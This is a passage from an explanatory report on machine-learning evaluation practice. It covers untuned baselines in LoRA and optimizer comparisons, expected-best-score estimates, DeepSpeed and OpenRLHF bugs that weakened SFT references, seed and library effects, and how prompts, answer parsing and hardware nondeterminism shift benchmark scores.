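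He et al. also found that using the same settings for every method can hurt the newer one. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, made little difference to most variants but cut LoRA-GA's score from 72.02 to 51.33. Another variant, HiRA, needs much higher learning rates than LoRA. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, it averaged 53.19 on a set of language-understanding tests, while LoRA averaged 69.76. If either variant had been the reference, these settings would have produced a large false gain for plain LoRA.

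Neither re-test rules out a variant that improves on LoRA. The tests by He and colleagues used one seed throughout, so they cannot rank methods that differ by a few tenths of a point. In their language-understanding tests, one variant, RaSA, scored 81.37 against 79.66 for LoRA. Lee and colleagues did not re-test LoRA-One, but they name it as a possible exception to their conclusion because its developers tuned both methods' learning rates and still reported a lead of about 2%. LoRA-One had no clear advantage in the language-understanding tests by He and colleagues, but those tests used a much smaller model of another type. The two studies do show that a lead over LoRA at one learning rate is very weak evidence of a better method. Alignment researchers have made similar comparisons, training variants of DPO under a single setting and running SFT references with badly chosen hyperparameters.

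### New optimizers against AdamW

The same problem arises in pretraining. Developers usually train with AdamW, and researchers have proposed many replacements, often claiming they train a model 1.4 to 2 times faster. *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026), a survey of these optimizers, points out that differences in tuning effort make it hard to tell whether an optimizer is better or the comparison favoured it.

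*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) separately tuned eleven optimizers, including AdamW. It defined an optimizer's speedup as the amount of data AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the amount that optimizer needs. A speedup of 2 means that the optimizer reaches the same loss with half the data.

They traced many claims of a twofold speedup to a weak reference. At least five earlier papers had used AdamW with settings from the GPT-3 training recipe. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer that was no faster than the tuned AdamW could therefore still show a twofold speedup over the untuned reference.

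Each optimizer has to be tuned separately for a fair comparison, because the best settings differ. Weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero, worked best at about 0.1 for AdamW and at about 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimizer. Wen and colleagues varied one hyperparameter at a time over a grid, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until no change met that threshold. In one such search, a longer warm-up and smaller batches lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263. They ran the full search for six combinations of model size and amount of data. For six larger combinations, they re-tuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had changed with scale, and for models with 1.2 billion parameters, they extrapolated the best values from the trend.

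No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as this AdamW, even on the smallest models, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best were only about 1.1 times as fast. Tuning explains only part of the difference between 2 and 1.1, because the advantage over a well-tuned AdamW also shrank as the models grew. The remaining speedup did not produce better results on ten standard benchmarks, where AdamW averaged 67.15 and Muon, one of the strongest competitors, averaged 66.98.

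One of the earlier claims held up fairly well. The optimizer Soap's developers had tuned AdamW separately and reported a speedup of 1.4, which Wen and colleagues describe as one of the claims closest to their own measurements. We would expect this if poor tuning of the reference caused the larger claims.

Carefully tuned comparisons can still disagree. Semenov and colleagues, in a similar study done at the same time, found that the optimizers Mars and AdEMaMix beat Muon, while Wen and colleagues found that Muon beat Mars. Wen and colleagues attribute this mostly to batch size. Semenov and colleagues' most thoroughly tuned experiments used at most 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per batch, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. The two groups also searched different ranges of learning rates on the larger models. Both rankings may be right for the conditions in which each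 group tuned.

### Expected best score

A tuned score is hard to interpret without knowing how much tuning produced it, since a method will usually look better after fifty attempts than after two. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed reporting the expected best score as a function of the tuning budget. This is the average score a laboratory would get by trying $n$ randomly chosen settings and keeping the best.

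The formula follows from the fact that the best of $n$ scores is at most $v$ only if all $n$ scores are at most $v$. If $V$ is the score of one random trial and $V_n^*$ the best of $n$, then $P(V_n^* \le v) = P(V \le v)^n$, and therefore

$$E[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\,\big[P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n\big]$$

The scores should come from validation data, so that choosing the best setting doesn't use up the test set.

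The LoRA and PiSSA scores can serve as a small example, if we treat them as validation scores. Suppose that a laboratory picks each trial's learning rate at random from $2\times10^{-6}$, $2\times10^{-5}$, $2\times10^{-4}$ and $2\times10^{-3}$, and may pick the same one twice. LoRA's four scores are 1.27, 21.48, 48.37 and 49.60. With two trials, the best score is 1.27 only if both trials pick the worst rate, which has a probability of 1/16. The probabilities for the other three scores are 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, so

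$$E[V_2^*] = \frac{1(1.27) + 3(21.48) + 5(48.37) + 7(49.60)}{16} = 40.92$$

| Trials | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.18 | 37.19 |
| 2 | 40.92 | 43.56 |
| 4 | 47.45 | 47.22 |
| 8 | 49.37 | 48.85 |

PiSSA is ahead with one or two trials because it does less badly at the extreme rates, and LoRA is slightly ahead with four or more. If a laboratory gave PiSSA four trials and LoRA one, it would report an average gain of 17 points for PiSSA, even though LoRA has the higher peak.

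Dodge and colleagues found such a crossover when they compared logistic regression, a simple statistical method, with a neural network at judging the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about ten trials, and the network had the higher score for larger budgets. Most papers don't report enough for readers to make this comparison. Of fifty papers they sampled from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported the number of settings tried and 8% the range searched.

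In practice, researchers don't know the true probabilities and put the observed frequencies from their own $B$ trials into the formula. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that for more than one trial this gives too low a value on average. The formula allows the same observed trial to count more than once, whereas a fresh search would draw new settings each time. Their unbiased alternative averages the best score over every possible group of $n$ different trials:

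$$\hat U_n = \frac{1}{\binom{B}{n}} \sum_{j=n}^{B} \binom{j-1}{n-1}\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the $j$-th lowest observed score, and $\binom{j-1}{n-1}$ counts the groups in which it is the best. If LoRA's four scores were a random sample from a wider search, the original formula would estimate 40.92 for two trials and the corrected one 44.50.

The bias can reverse a comparison. In a simulation by Tang and colleagues with 25 trials per method, the original formula ranked the weaker of two text classifiers higher for budgets of 20 to 25 trials. They also found that 95% confidence intervals for the expected best score, when computed by the common method of resampling the observed trials, contained the true value only about 70% of the time for a budget of 20 trials out of 50.

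### Identical settings and equal budgets

A fair comparison needs some things to be identical, such as the starting model, the training data and the test. The learning rate should be tuned separately for each method, because a value that suits one can ruin another. An equal tuning budget gives each method the same number of trials, or the same amount of computing, for finding its settings.

Equal tuning budgets can still be unfair when one method has more hyperparameters. Testing every combination of three values for three hyperparameters takes 27 trials. A new method with two more hyperparameters would need 243 trials for the same coverage, so an equal number of trials favours the simpler reference. Varying one hyperparameter at a time, as Wen and colleagues did, requires fewer trials but can miss settings that only work well together. The re-test by He and colleagues searched only over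 learning rates and left most of the variants' own extra hyperparameters at recommended values, so it may understate how well some variants can perform.

Prior knowledge of a method works like extra tuning trials that go unreported. Researchers who have used LoRA for years know roughly where its best learning rate lies. In the example with four rates, someone who knew enough to choose only between $2\times10^{-5}$ and $2\times10^{-4}$ would get an average of 48.99 from a single LoRA trial. Someone without that knowledge would need about six trials to do as well. Dodge and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure this advantage in general, and they recommend reporting the search range along with the number of trials. An old method's usual range can also be wrong for a new method. A search that starts at $2\times10^{-4}$ includes LoRA's peak on Qwen3-0.6B but misses PiSSA's by a factor of ten.

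Trials can also differ greatly in computing time. In Dodge and colleagues' sentiment experiment, one trial took 1.56 seconds for logistic regression on a CPU and 39 seconds for the neural network on a GPU. In a comparison by He and colleagues, one training run took 4 hours 42 minutes for LoRA and 39 hours 31 minutes for the original version of RandLoRA, a LoRA variant. Giving both methods the same number of trials would therefore give RandLoRA more than eight times as much computing time, while giving them equal computing time would allow LoRA about eight times as many trials.

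Which budget to equalize depends on the claim. To show that a method can reach a higher score than the reference, researchers need to bring both close to their peaks, and they can give more trials to whichever is harder to tune. To show that a method is the better choice for someone who can do only two runs, they should compare both after two runs each. PiSSA's advantage at small budgets in the example would help that person, but it is an advantage in ease of tuning, and a paper would be wrong to present it as higher accuracy.

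If the budgets can't be made equal, it is safer to give the reference the larger one. Dodge and colleagues point out that a new method that wins with less tuning than the reference would also win with more. If the new method had the larger budget, the extra tuning alone could explain its win. Their example is a language model tuned by its developers for 1,500 rounds. A less thoroughly tuned competitor that beats this model is probably better, but if it loses, the comparison doesn't show which is better.

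Even a large search finds the best settings only for the software it runs in. The developers of Sophia, an optimizer with a claimed twofold speedup, had tuned AdamW's learning rate. But according to Wen and colleagues, the developers' code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it is with proper shuffling. When Wen and colleagues shuffled the data properly and retuned AdamW, they found no significant speedup from Sophia on models with fewer than 500 million parameters.

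## Training code: how faults in shared software weaken a reference

The shuffling fault behind Sophia's apparent speedup was in code that Sophia's own developers used. A fault in a shared library can do more damage because many laboratories train their reference methods with the same few libraries. A library that computes a wrong update usually gives no error message, so several papers may report reference scores that are too low, and their agreement makes the scores look reliable.

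In April 2026, researchers in Switzerland described such a case in work on mathematical reasoning. The usual recipe has two stages, SFT on worked solutions and then reinforcement learning (RL) with checkable answers. A series of papers had proposed mixing the two in a single stage and reported higher scores than the usual recipe. The Swiss researchers found that two software faults had weakened many of the SFT references in these papers. With correct code, the two-stage recipe scored higher on mathematics tests than all five mixed methods they examined.

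### Five mixed methods and their SFT references

The five methods use expert solutions in different ways. For each question, LUFFY trains on seven answers from the model itself and one from a stronger model. ReLIFT alternates RL with SFT on the questions the model fails. SRFT adds an SFT loss to an RL loss, with weights that depend on how uncertain the model is. Prefix-RFT gives the model the beginning of an expert solution and lets it write the rest. HPT uses SFT on a question if all the model's attempts fail, and RL otherwise.

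| Method | Where its SFT reference came from | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | trained with the OpenRLHF library | both software faults |
| Prefix-RFT | taken from LUFFY | the same faults, inherited |
| ReLIFT | trained with the Llama-Factory library | probably the gradient fault, but the exact settings are unpublished |
| SRFT | trained at a tenth of the other papers' learning rate | poor tuning |
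| HPT | not described in detail | unknown, though its developers say they followed earlier work closely |

The mixed methods ran on other software, so the faults lowered only the reference's score. If both had run on the faulty code, part of the error might have cancelled out.

### Gradients that never reached the optimizer

The larger fault was in DeepSpeed, a library that spreads the training of a large model over many GPUs. A batch of 64 long solutions rarely fits into GPU memory at once, so the software splits it into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each, adds up the gradients and only then updates the weights. To save more memory, users can offload the optimizer to the CPU, which then stores AdamW's running averages and calculates the update. This requires moving the gradients from the GPU to the CPU.

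In September 2024, a change to this code, DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, was meant to correct a fault in how the library added up gradients, but it introduced another. From then on, the software sent only the first micro-batch's gradient to the CPU and dropped the others. According to the description of the eventual repair, DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, somebody pointed this out in a comment on the change. The fault nevertheless stayed in the library until 2026. It affected only users who offloaded the optimizer, split their batches and chose one of two memory-saving modes.

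Take a model with two weights and a batch of two micro-batches. Suppose that the first micro-batch has the gradient $(4, 0)$ and the second has $(0, 4)$. The correct gradient for the batch is their average, while the faulty code keeps only the first half of the sum:

$$\text{correct: } \tfrac{1}{2}(4,0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0,4) = (2,2) \qquad\quad \text{faulty: } \tfrac{1}{2}(4,0) = (2,0)$$

The faulty gradient has a length of 2 instead of 2.83, and the second weight gets no gradient from this batch. The shorter length matters less than the missing examples, because AdamW divides each gradient by its typical recent size. With eight micro-batches, seven eighths of the training examples in each batch have no effect on the weights.

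A laboratory that reports a batch size of 64 may therefore have trained with a batch size of 8. Lee and colleagues showed in experiments that the best learning rate for LoRA can change several-fold with batch size, so a learning rate chosen for the reported batch size may be wrong for the real one. Training still looks normal because each update is a reasonable step based on part of the data.

### A mean of means

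OpenRLHF, which uses DeepSpeed, had a second fault in the way it averaged the loss. During SFT, the loss measures how badly the model predicts each token of the expert solution, and the software should average it over all tokens in the batch. In OpenRLHF, each GPU averaged over its own tokens, and the software then averaged the results from the GPUs. If GPU $k$ holds $n_k$ tokens with a total loss of $S_k$, and there are $D$ GPUs, the two versions are

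$$L_{\text{correct}} = \frac{\sum_k S_k}{\sum_k n_k} \qquad\quad L_{\text{faulty}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_k \frac{S_k}{n_k}$$

Averaging the mean losses from each GPU generally gives the wrong loss per token unless every GPU holds the same number of tokens or has the same average loss. Suppose one GPU has 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, and another has 1,800 tokens with an average loss of 0.5. The total loss is 200 + 900 = 1,100 over 2,000 tokens, so the correct average is 0.55. The faulty version gives (1.0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

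For training, the weight of each token matters more than the average itself. The faulty version gives each token on the first GPU a weight of 1/400 and each token on the second a weight of 1/3,600, so tokens in the short batch count nine times as much as tokens in the long one. The weights also depend on which solutions share a GPU, so the same data and settings can produce a different model when the number of GPUs changes.

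In the repaired code, each GPU divides its total loss by the number of tokens across all GPUs, then multiplies by $D$ to cancel the software's later division by $D$ when it averages. In the example, the two GPUs contribute 0.2 and 0.9, which average to 0.55.

### Repairing the reference step by step

To measure the effect of each fault, the Swiss researchers trained the SFT reference with each combination of repairs. They also trained it with verl, a separate library that has neither fault.

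| Training software | Average score of the SFT model |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF and DeepSpeed, both faults | 48.3 |
| only the loss averaging repaired | 49.1 |
| only the gradient fault repaired | 53.4 |
| both repaired | 54.0 |
| verl | 53.8 |

Repairing the gradient fault alone adds 5.1 points, and repairing the averaging alone adds 0.8. Repairing both adds 5.7 points, close to the sum of the separate gains, so the faults hardly interact. The repaired code scores within 0.2 points of verl. We would expect a larger difference if OpenRLHF had a third fault of similar importance, but this comparison would not reveal a mistake that both libraries share.

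A mixed method exactly as good as correctly trained SFT would have scored almost 6 points higher than the faulty reference.

SRFT's reference was weak because its learning rate was low, so repairing the software would not have corrected it. Better tuning would also not have restored the lost gradients.

### The revised ranking

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialized in mathematics, correct SFT followed by 500 steps of RL averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, while the best mixed method, SRFT, averaged 53.2.

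The gap was much larger on Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model. These are averages over the five tests for which every method had a score:

| Method | Average score, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|
| SFT, then RL | 43.7 |
| SFT alone | 33.9 |
| HPT | 21.5 |
| Prefix-RFT | 17.0 |
| SRFT | 16.2 |
| ReLIFT | 15.6 |
| LUFFY | 14.4 |

Even without any RL, the SFT model is 12.4 points ahead of the best mixed method. A likely reason is that a model learns little from RL until it can solve some of the problems. GRPO, the RL algorithm that several of these methods build on, judges each answer only relative to the other answers to the same question. If all the answers are wrong, or all are right, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. With eight attempts per problem, a model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail every attempt in $0.98^8 \approx 85\%$ of cases. At a success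 rate of 60%, all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed in less than 2% of cases.

The training records fit this explanation. After SFT, RL on the Llama model began at a reward of about 60%, whereas LUFFY and ReLIFT never got above 30% in 500 steps. LUFFY includes one expert answer for each question, but the other seven come from a model that usually fails.

The two-stage recipe used more computation than LUFFY or ReLIFT in the main comparison on Qwen. The Swiss researchers estimate that SFT took $2.43 \times 10^{19}$ arithmetic operations and that 50 steps of RL took another $1.20 \times 10^{19}$. At that rate, SFT and 500 steps of RL would take about $14.4 \times 10^{19}$, compared with their estimates of $6.65 \times 10^{19}$ for LUFFY and $8.76 \times 10^{19}$ for ReLIFT. A shortened run, with only 50 steps of RL at five times the learning rate, gives a fairer comparison with these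 two methods. It took $3.63 \times 10^{19}$ operations and scored 55.6, still 2.4 points above SRFT.

### How much the re-test establishes

Most of the mixed methods' scores in this comparison are copied from their own papers, some of which used a different chat template, the fixed text that surrounds each question. This weakens the re-test, because it compares a new measurement of the two-stage recipe with old measurements of the mixed methods. A better template might have raised a mixed method's score by several points. That could matter for the recipe's 3.8-point lead on Qwen, but it is unlikely to explain the 22.2-point lead on Llama.

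The Swiss researchers reran two of the rivals, LUFFY and ReLIFT, with only one seed each, and both scored below their published results. Chance could explain the lower scores, as could a difference in set-up that put the rivals at a disadvantage. The leads of 3.8 and 22.2 points do not depend on these reruns, because they are measured against the published scores of SRFT and HPT.

The two-stage recipe also didn't have the best results outside mathematics. On three tests, mostly of science and general knowledge, it averaged 59.9 on Qwen, below SRFT at 62.5 and about level with ReLIFT at 59.5. SFT alone averaged 52.4 and did no better than guessing on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Someone who wants a model for more than mathematics could still have a reason to prefer SRFT.

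The re-test leaves open whether mixing could help after a sound SFT stage, as the Swiss researchers acknowledge. The papers on mixed methods presented them as replacements for the two-stage recipe and did not test this combination. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on up to 889,000 worked solutions and fitted curves of score against compute to estimate the ceiling each method would approach with unlimited training. When they started from a thoroughly trained SFT model, plain RL did better than the mixed methods, with an estimated ceiling of 74.3 for the best plain RL algorithm and 72.7 for LUFFY, the best mixed method.

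These ceilings are extrapolations, so a difference of 1.6 points is weak evidence. Ding and colleagues also found that training with LUFFY and HPT (which they call UPT) was notably efficient when it started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The Swiss researchers reached the opposite conclusion for that model. Both groups favour SFT followed by RL for the highest final score, but it is less settled whether mixed training is a more efficient alternative.

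### When a repair changes the reference

Fixing a fault in a shared library changes every reference that laboratories train with it. A laboratory that upgrades DeepSpeed and reruns its SFT reference with the same settings file may get 53.4 instead of 48.3. If it then compared a newly trained method with the old score, the reported gain would include about 5 points that came from the upgrade.

A setting's meaning can also change while its name stays the same. In March 2026, justinvyu (2026), a developer of another training library, corrected the option "token_mean", which had averaged over micro-batches instead of over all tokens. The corrected version kept the name, and the old behaviour is now called "token_mean_legacy". Two papers that both report using "token_mean" may therefore have trained on different losses.

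More faults in DeepSpeed came to light after the first repair. One of them, described in DeepSpeed's *Fix BF16_Optimizer last-microbatch grad leak under ZeRO-1*, involved the last micro-batch of each batch. The GPUs pooled their gradients before the software had added this micro-batch, so each GPU used only its own share of it. With $W$ GPUs and $k$ micro-batches, the missing part of the gradient is

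$$\frac{W-1}{W} \times \frac{1}{k}$$

On two GPUs, this is 1/32 of the gradient with 16 micro-batches and 1/8 with four. Splitting a batch into more micro-batches should not change the result, but here it did. The developers trained a small model twice on the same data in the same order, both times in batches of 64 examples. The final loss was 6.896 with 16 micro-batches and 6.999 with four. Without DeepSpeed, the two losses differed by only 0.0002.

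DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step* describes another configuration, in which the offloading code dropped every gradient except the last one. All these faults need particular combinations of settings, so most DeepSpeed users may never have encountered them. But if a paper names only the library, readers cannot tell whether its reference was affected.

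### Seeds that had no effect

A software fault can also hide the noise in scores while leaving them plausible. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ* (Li, 2026) compared SFT with several preference-training methods in one shared framework and ran most of them with several seeds. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DPO scored exactly 51.18% on a school mathematics test with each of three seeds.

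The seed should have changed the order of the training examples. The framework is built on PyTorch, whose data shuffler uses seed 0 unless it receives another. An appendix explains that Li's framework never passed the seed on, though Li describes the problem as a hidden bug in PyTorch. Nothing else in the three training runs was random, so they made identical updates.

Three identical runs contain no more information than one, so the standard error of a difference between two methods is still $\sigma\sqrt{2}$ instead of the $\sigma\sqrt{2/3}$ that three independent runs would give. Worse, identical runs make $\sigma$ look like zero, so even a tiny difference seems certain.

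Li corrected the fault and retrained five methods with three working seeds.

| Method | Score with the fault | Three seeds after the repair | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 | 53.90, 55.19, 53.98 | 54.36 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54, 52.16, 52.01 | 52.24 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33, 53.22, 48.90 | 51.15 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58, 49.43, 48.22 | 49.08 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85, 38.06, 41.09 | 38.67 |

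The order of the averages stayed the same, and SFT's lead over the other methods is fairly clear. The order of IPO, KTO and DPO is less certain, because KTO's best run beat every IPO run and its worst scored below two of the three DPO runs. For DPO and SimPO, the original score was higher than all three new ones, so the single data order the fault imposed seems to have been lucky for them. A new method that scored 50.5 would have been below DPO's original score but above all three of its new ones.

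Li's reruns cover only part of the study. For a model with 3 billion parameters, two DPO runs scored 16.45 and 12.43, and the other methods had one run each. Li did not repeat the experiments on the smallest and largest models, and the main results still list some of their spreads as 0.0. The fault also may not fully explain the results. In Li's larger comparison of DPO variants, 12 of the 20 ended training with identical losses across five seeds, but all 20 varied somewhat in accuracy, and Li doesn't explain why.

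### The same algorithm in different libraries

Two libraries can also give different results when neither contains an obvious mistake. In 2018, Henderson and colleagues showed that even two groups of runs from the same reinforcement learning experiment could produce very different distributions of scores, and called for fuller reporting of settings and code.

In the Leiden University master's thesis *How Stable are Baselines*, Janssens (2025) compared three widely used algorithms (PPO, TD3 and SAC) in the libraries Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL and TorchRL. Each algorithm learned to control simulated robots, with five seeds per experiment. With settings as close as possible to those in the original papers, 38.9% of the results matched the published ones, 31.5% were worse and 29.6% were better. Some of these differences may come from the simulator, because the original papers used older versions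 of the tasks.

Janssens then read the code and found many small differences. One is in how the code handles time limits. A simulated robot's episode may end because the robot has fallen over or because it has reached the limit of 1,000 steps. In the second case the robot could have kept earning rewards, so the algorithm should add an estimate of their value. If the robot earns 1 point per step and each later step counts for 1% less than the one before, these future rewards are worth about 100 points. The PPO versions in Stable-Baselines3 and TorchRL add this estimate, while CleanRL's version counts the future rewards as zero.

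Surprisingly, CleanRL's PPO did better than the other two at balancing a double pendulum. Janssens suspects that the handling of time limits is the reason but did not test this separately. The thesis shows that the libraries differ in performance, but not which lines of code are responsible.

The libraries can also count training steps differently. Users often run several copies of a simulation at once to save time. With four copies and a budget of one million steps, TD3 collects one million steps in total in Stable-Baselines3, while in CleanRL it collects four million. This is because CleanRL counts one step each time all four copies advance. Two papers could therefore report the same training budget even though one used four times as much data.

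Janssens could only partly match the libraries' settings. TD3 in CleanRL has two hidden layers of 256 units each, which users can change only by editing the code, while the Stable-Baselines3 version defaults to layers of 400 and 300 units. Janssens did not change a setting unless all three libraries let users adjust it, so some of the measured differences between implementations come from different hyperparameters.

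The ranking of the three algorithms mostly stayed the same across libraries when the libraries used the same settings, with exceptions on tasks such as swimming and walking. When each library used its own default settings, the ranking arguably changed in half of the experiments. Five seeds are few for such noisy algorithms, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Still, a researcher who compares a new method with "PPO at default settings" could find a large gain or none, depending on the library.

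An earlier study by Hundal and colleagues, which Janssens summarizes, found even larger differences on 56 Atari games. With the original hyperparameters, PPO implementations from three libraries beat human players on half of the games, while those from two other libraries did so on fewer than 15%.

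## Test settings: prompts, answer parsing and copied scores

A model's test score depends on the settings of the evaluation harness as well as on the model's weights. For example, changing the wording of the prompt or the rule for finding the final result in an answer can change the score.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested several open models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. They gave each question both as plain text and inside the model's official chat template. With each format, they used both greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and sampling, which draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. The sampled scores are averages over 16 answers per question.

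| Model | Plain, greedy | Plain, sampled | Template, greedy | Template, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.2 | 68.5 | 50.6 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6 | 81.8 | 82.2 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.6 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 38.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.6 | 39.6 | 38.8 | 38.2 |

With greedy decoding, the template lowers the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, by 21.6 points and that of its instruction-tuned version by only 1.4. Only the instruction-tuned version was trained with the template. A researcher who used the template for both models would find that instruction tuning adds 31.6 points, compared with 11.4 when both are given plain text.

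### How much each setting matters

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how other settings affect the scores of up to nine reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They used MATH-500 and two small sets of competition problems, AIME'24 (30 questions) and AMC'23 (40 questions). One more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points on AIME'24, 2.5 on AMC'23 and 0.2 on MATH-500.

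| Setting | What they varied | Largest reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 20 seeds | 15 points on AIME'24, 13 on AMC'23 |
| Temperature | 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p | 0 to 1 | 8 points |
| Hardware | five computing clusters | 8 points on AIME'24 |
| Evaluation software | two harnesses | 4.5 points on AIME'24 |

Temperature controls how often the model picks less probable tokens, and a temperature of 0 means greedy decoding. Top-p limits the choice to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

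Hochlehnert and colleagues describe the effect of the seed as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but the upper figure is probably a range between runs. If a model answers question $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$, independently of the other questions, the variance of its score on 30 questions is

$$\frac{1}{30^2}\sum_{i=1}^{30} p_i(1-p_i) \le \frac{1}{120}$$

so the standard deviation cannot exceed 9.1 points. In their later re-tests on AIME'24, most standard deviations were between 3 and 7 points. That is still one or two questions, and enough to reorder models whose true scores are close together.

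Some of the hardware effect is probably the same noise. With a standard deviation of 6 points between runs and ten runs per cluster, the best and worst of five equivalent clusters would differ by about 4.4 points on average. The difference between the two harnesses is even weaker evidence. One model scored 26.6 in both, and the second model scored 22.2 in one and 17.7 in the other, which is 20 correct answers against 16 over three runs of 30 questions each.

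The temperature effect is harder to attribute to chance, because Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged over seeds and found that accuracy tended to rise with temperature on all three tests. They recommend choosing temperature and top-p separately for each model, for the same reason that each training method needs its own learning rate.

The output limit is the number of tokens after which the harness cuts an answer off. A model that has not reached its final result by then usually gets no credit. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lower limits reduced scores, by amounts that depended on the model and the test. Training that only shortened answers could therefore raise the score under a tight limit.

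They also compared prompts and found that instruction-tuned models did best with a mathematics instruction inside the chat template. They did not vary the number of worked examples (solved problems included in the prompt to show the model what is expected). Published scores are a poor substitute for that experiment. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's developers report 55.4% on the full MATH test with four worked examples, and Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% on a 500-question subset of it with none. Because the test sets differ, the gap doesn't show that worked examples lower scores.

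Answer extraction can produce a gain by itself. Suppose that a model reaches the right result on a share $a$ of the questions, and that the harness recognizes a share $q$ of these right results. The score is then $aq$. If training changes $a_0$ to $a_1$ and $q_0$ to $q_1$, the gain is

$$a_1q_1 - a_0q_0 = \underbrace{(a_1-a_0)\,q_1}_{\text{better mathematics}} + \underbrace{a_0\,(q_1-q_0)}_{\text{more readable answers}}$$

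Many harnesses look for the final answer inside the LaTeX command \boxed. A model that solves 65% of the problems but boxes only three quarters of its correct answers scores 48.75%. Training that only teaches it to use the box every time raises its score by 16.25 points.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for the format of its answers, whether or not they were correct, raised its MATH-500 score by about 29 points. But format did not explain all of the improvement when the model trained on one example with rewards for correct answers, because its scores on some tests kept rising after the number of boxed answers had levelled off.

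### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Greedy decoding scores can vary with the hardware and batch size (here, the number of prompts processed together), even though greedy decoding involves no random choice and the same weights and prompt should always give the same text. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24, the standard deviation of the score across the combinations was 9.15 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues had found 6.3 points for the same model when they used sampling and changed the seed. A single greedy score for this model is therefore no easier for another laboratory to reproduce than a single sampled one. On MATH-500, which has far more questions, the standard deviation across the combinations was 1.04 points.

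The variation starts with rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Models usually run in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 1 and 0.0016 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

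Such differences rarely matter unless two tokens are almost equally probable. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer can change, and reasoning models write thousands of tokens where this can happen.

The order of addition can change even on one machine. *LLM-42* (2026), a paper on making inference repeatable, explains that servers group incoming requests into batches of varying size. The GPU code splits up its sums according to batch size. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified this as the main cause of the variation, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. Each calculation is repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control which other requests share a batch with theirs. *The Token Not Taken*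 (2026) points out that fixing the seed doesn't help, because the seed controls only the random choice of tokens.

Thinking Machines Lab also published GPU code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), this code makes matrix multiplication about 20% slower, and its results still depend on the type of GPU. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that some serving software has begun to adopt it. But not all serving software uses it by default, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes the effect of batch size as large enough to invalidate benchmark comparisons that ignore it.

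Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several times and reporting the average with error bars. For a single greedy run, they recommend 32-bit arithmetic, which reduced the standard deviation to zero on AIME'24 and to at most 0.23 points on MATH-500.

### Seven papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning

In 2025, several papers reported that reinforcement learning could improve a model's mathematics with little or no information about which answers were right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and reported a gain of 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points from training with true rewards.

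Soon afterwards, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined this paper and six other popular ones. They argued that the real size of the improvement was unclear in most of them, because the models' reported scores before training were far below those in standardized tests or in the developers' own reports. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below these higher figures for the model it had started from. They suspected that unsuitable prompts, parsers, temperatures and output limits had lowered the starting scores. If so, better test settings could have produced much of the gain without any training.

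Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at about 49% in the paper by Shao and colleagues, so it reached about 70% with random rewards and 78% with true ones. The gain depends on which measurement of the untrained model is subtracted:

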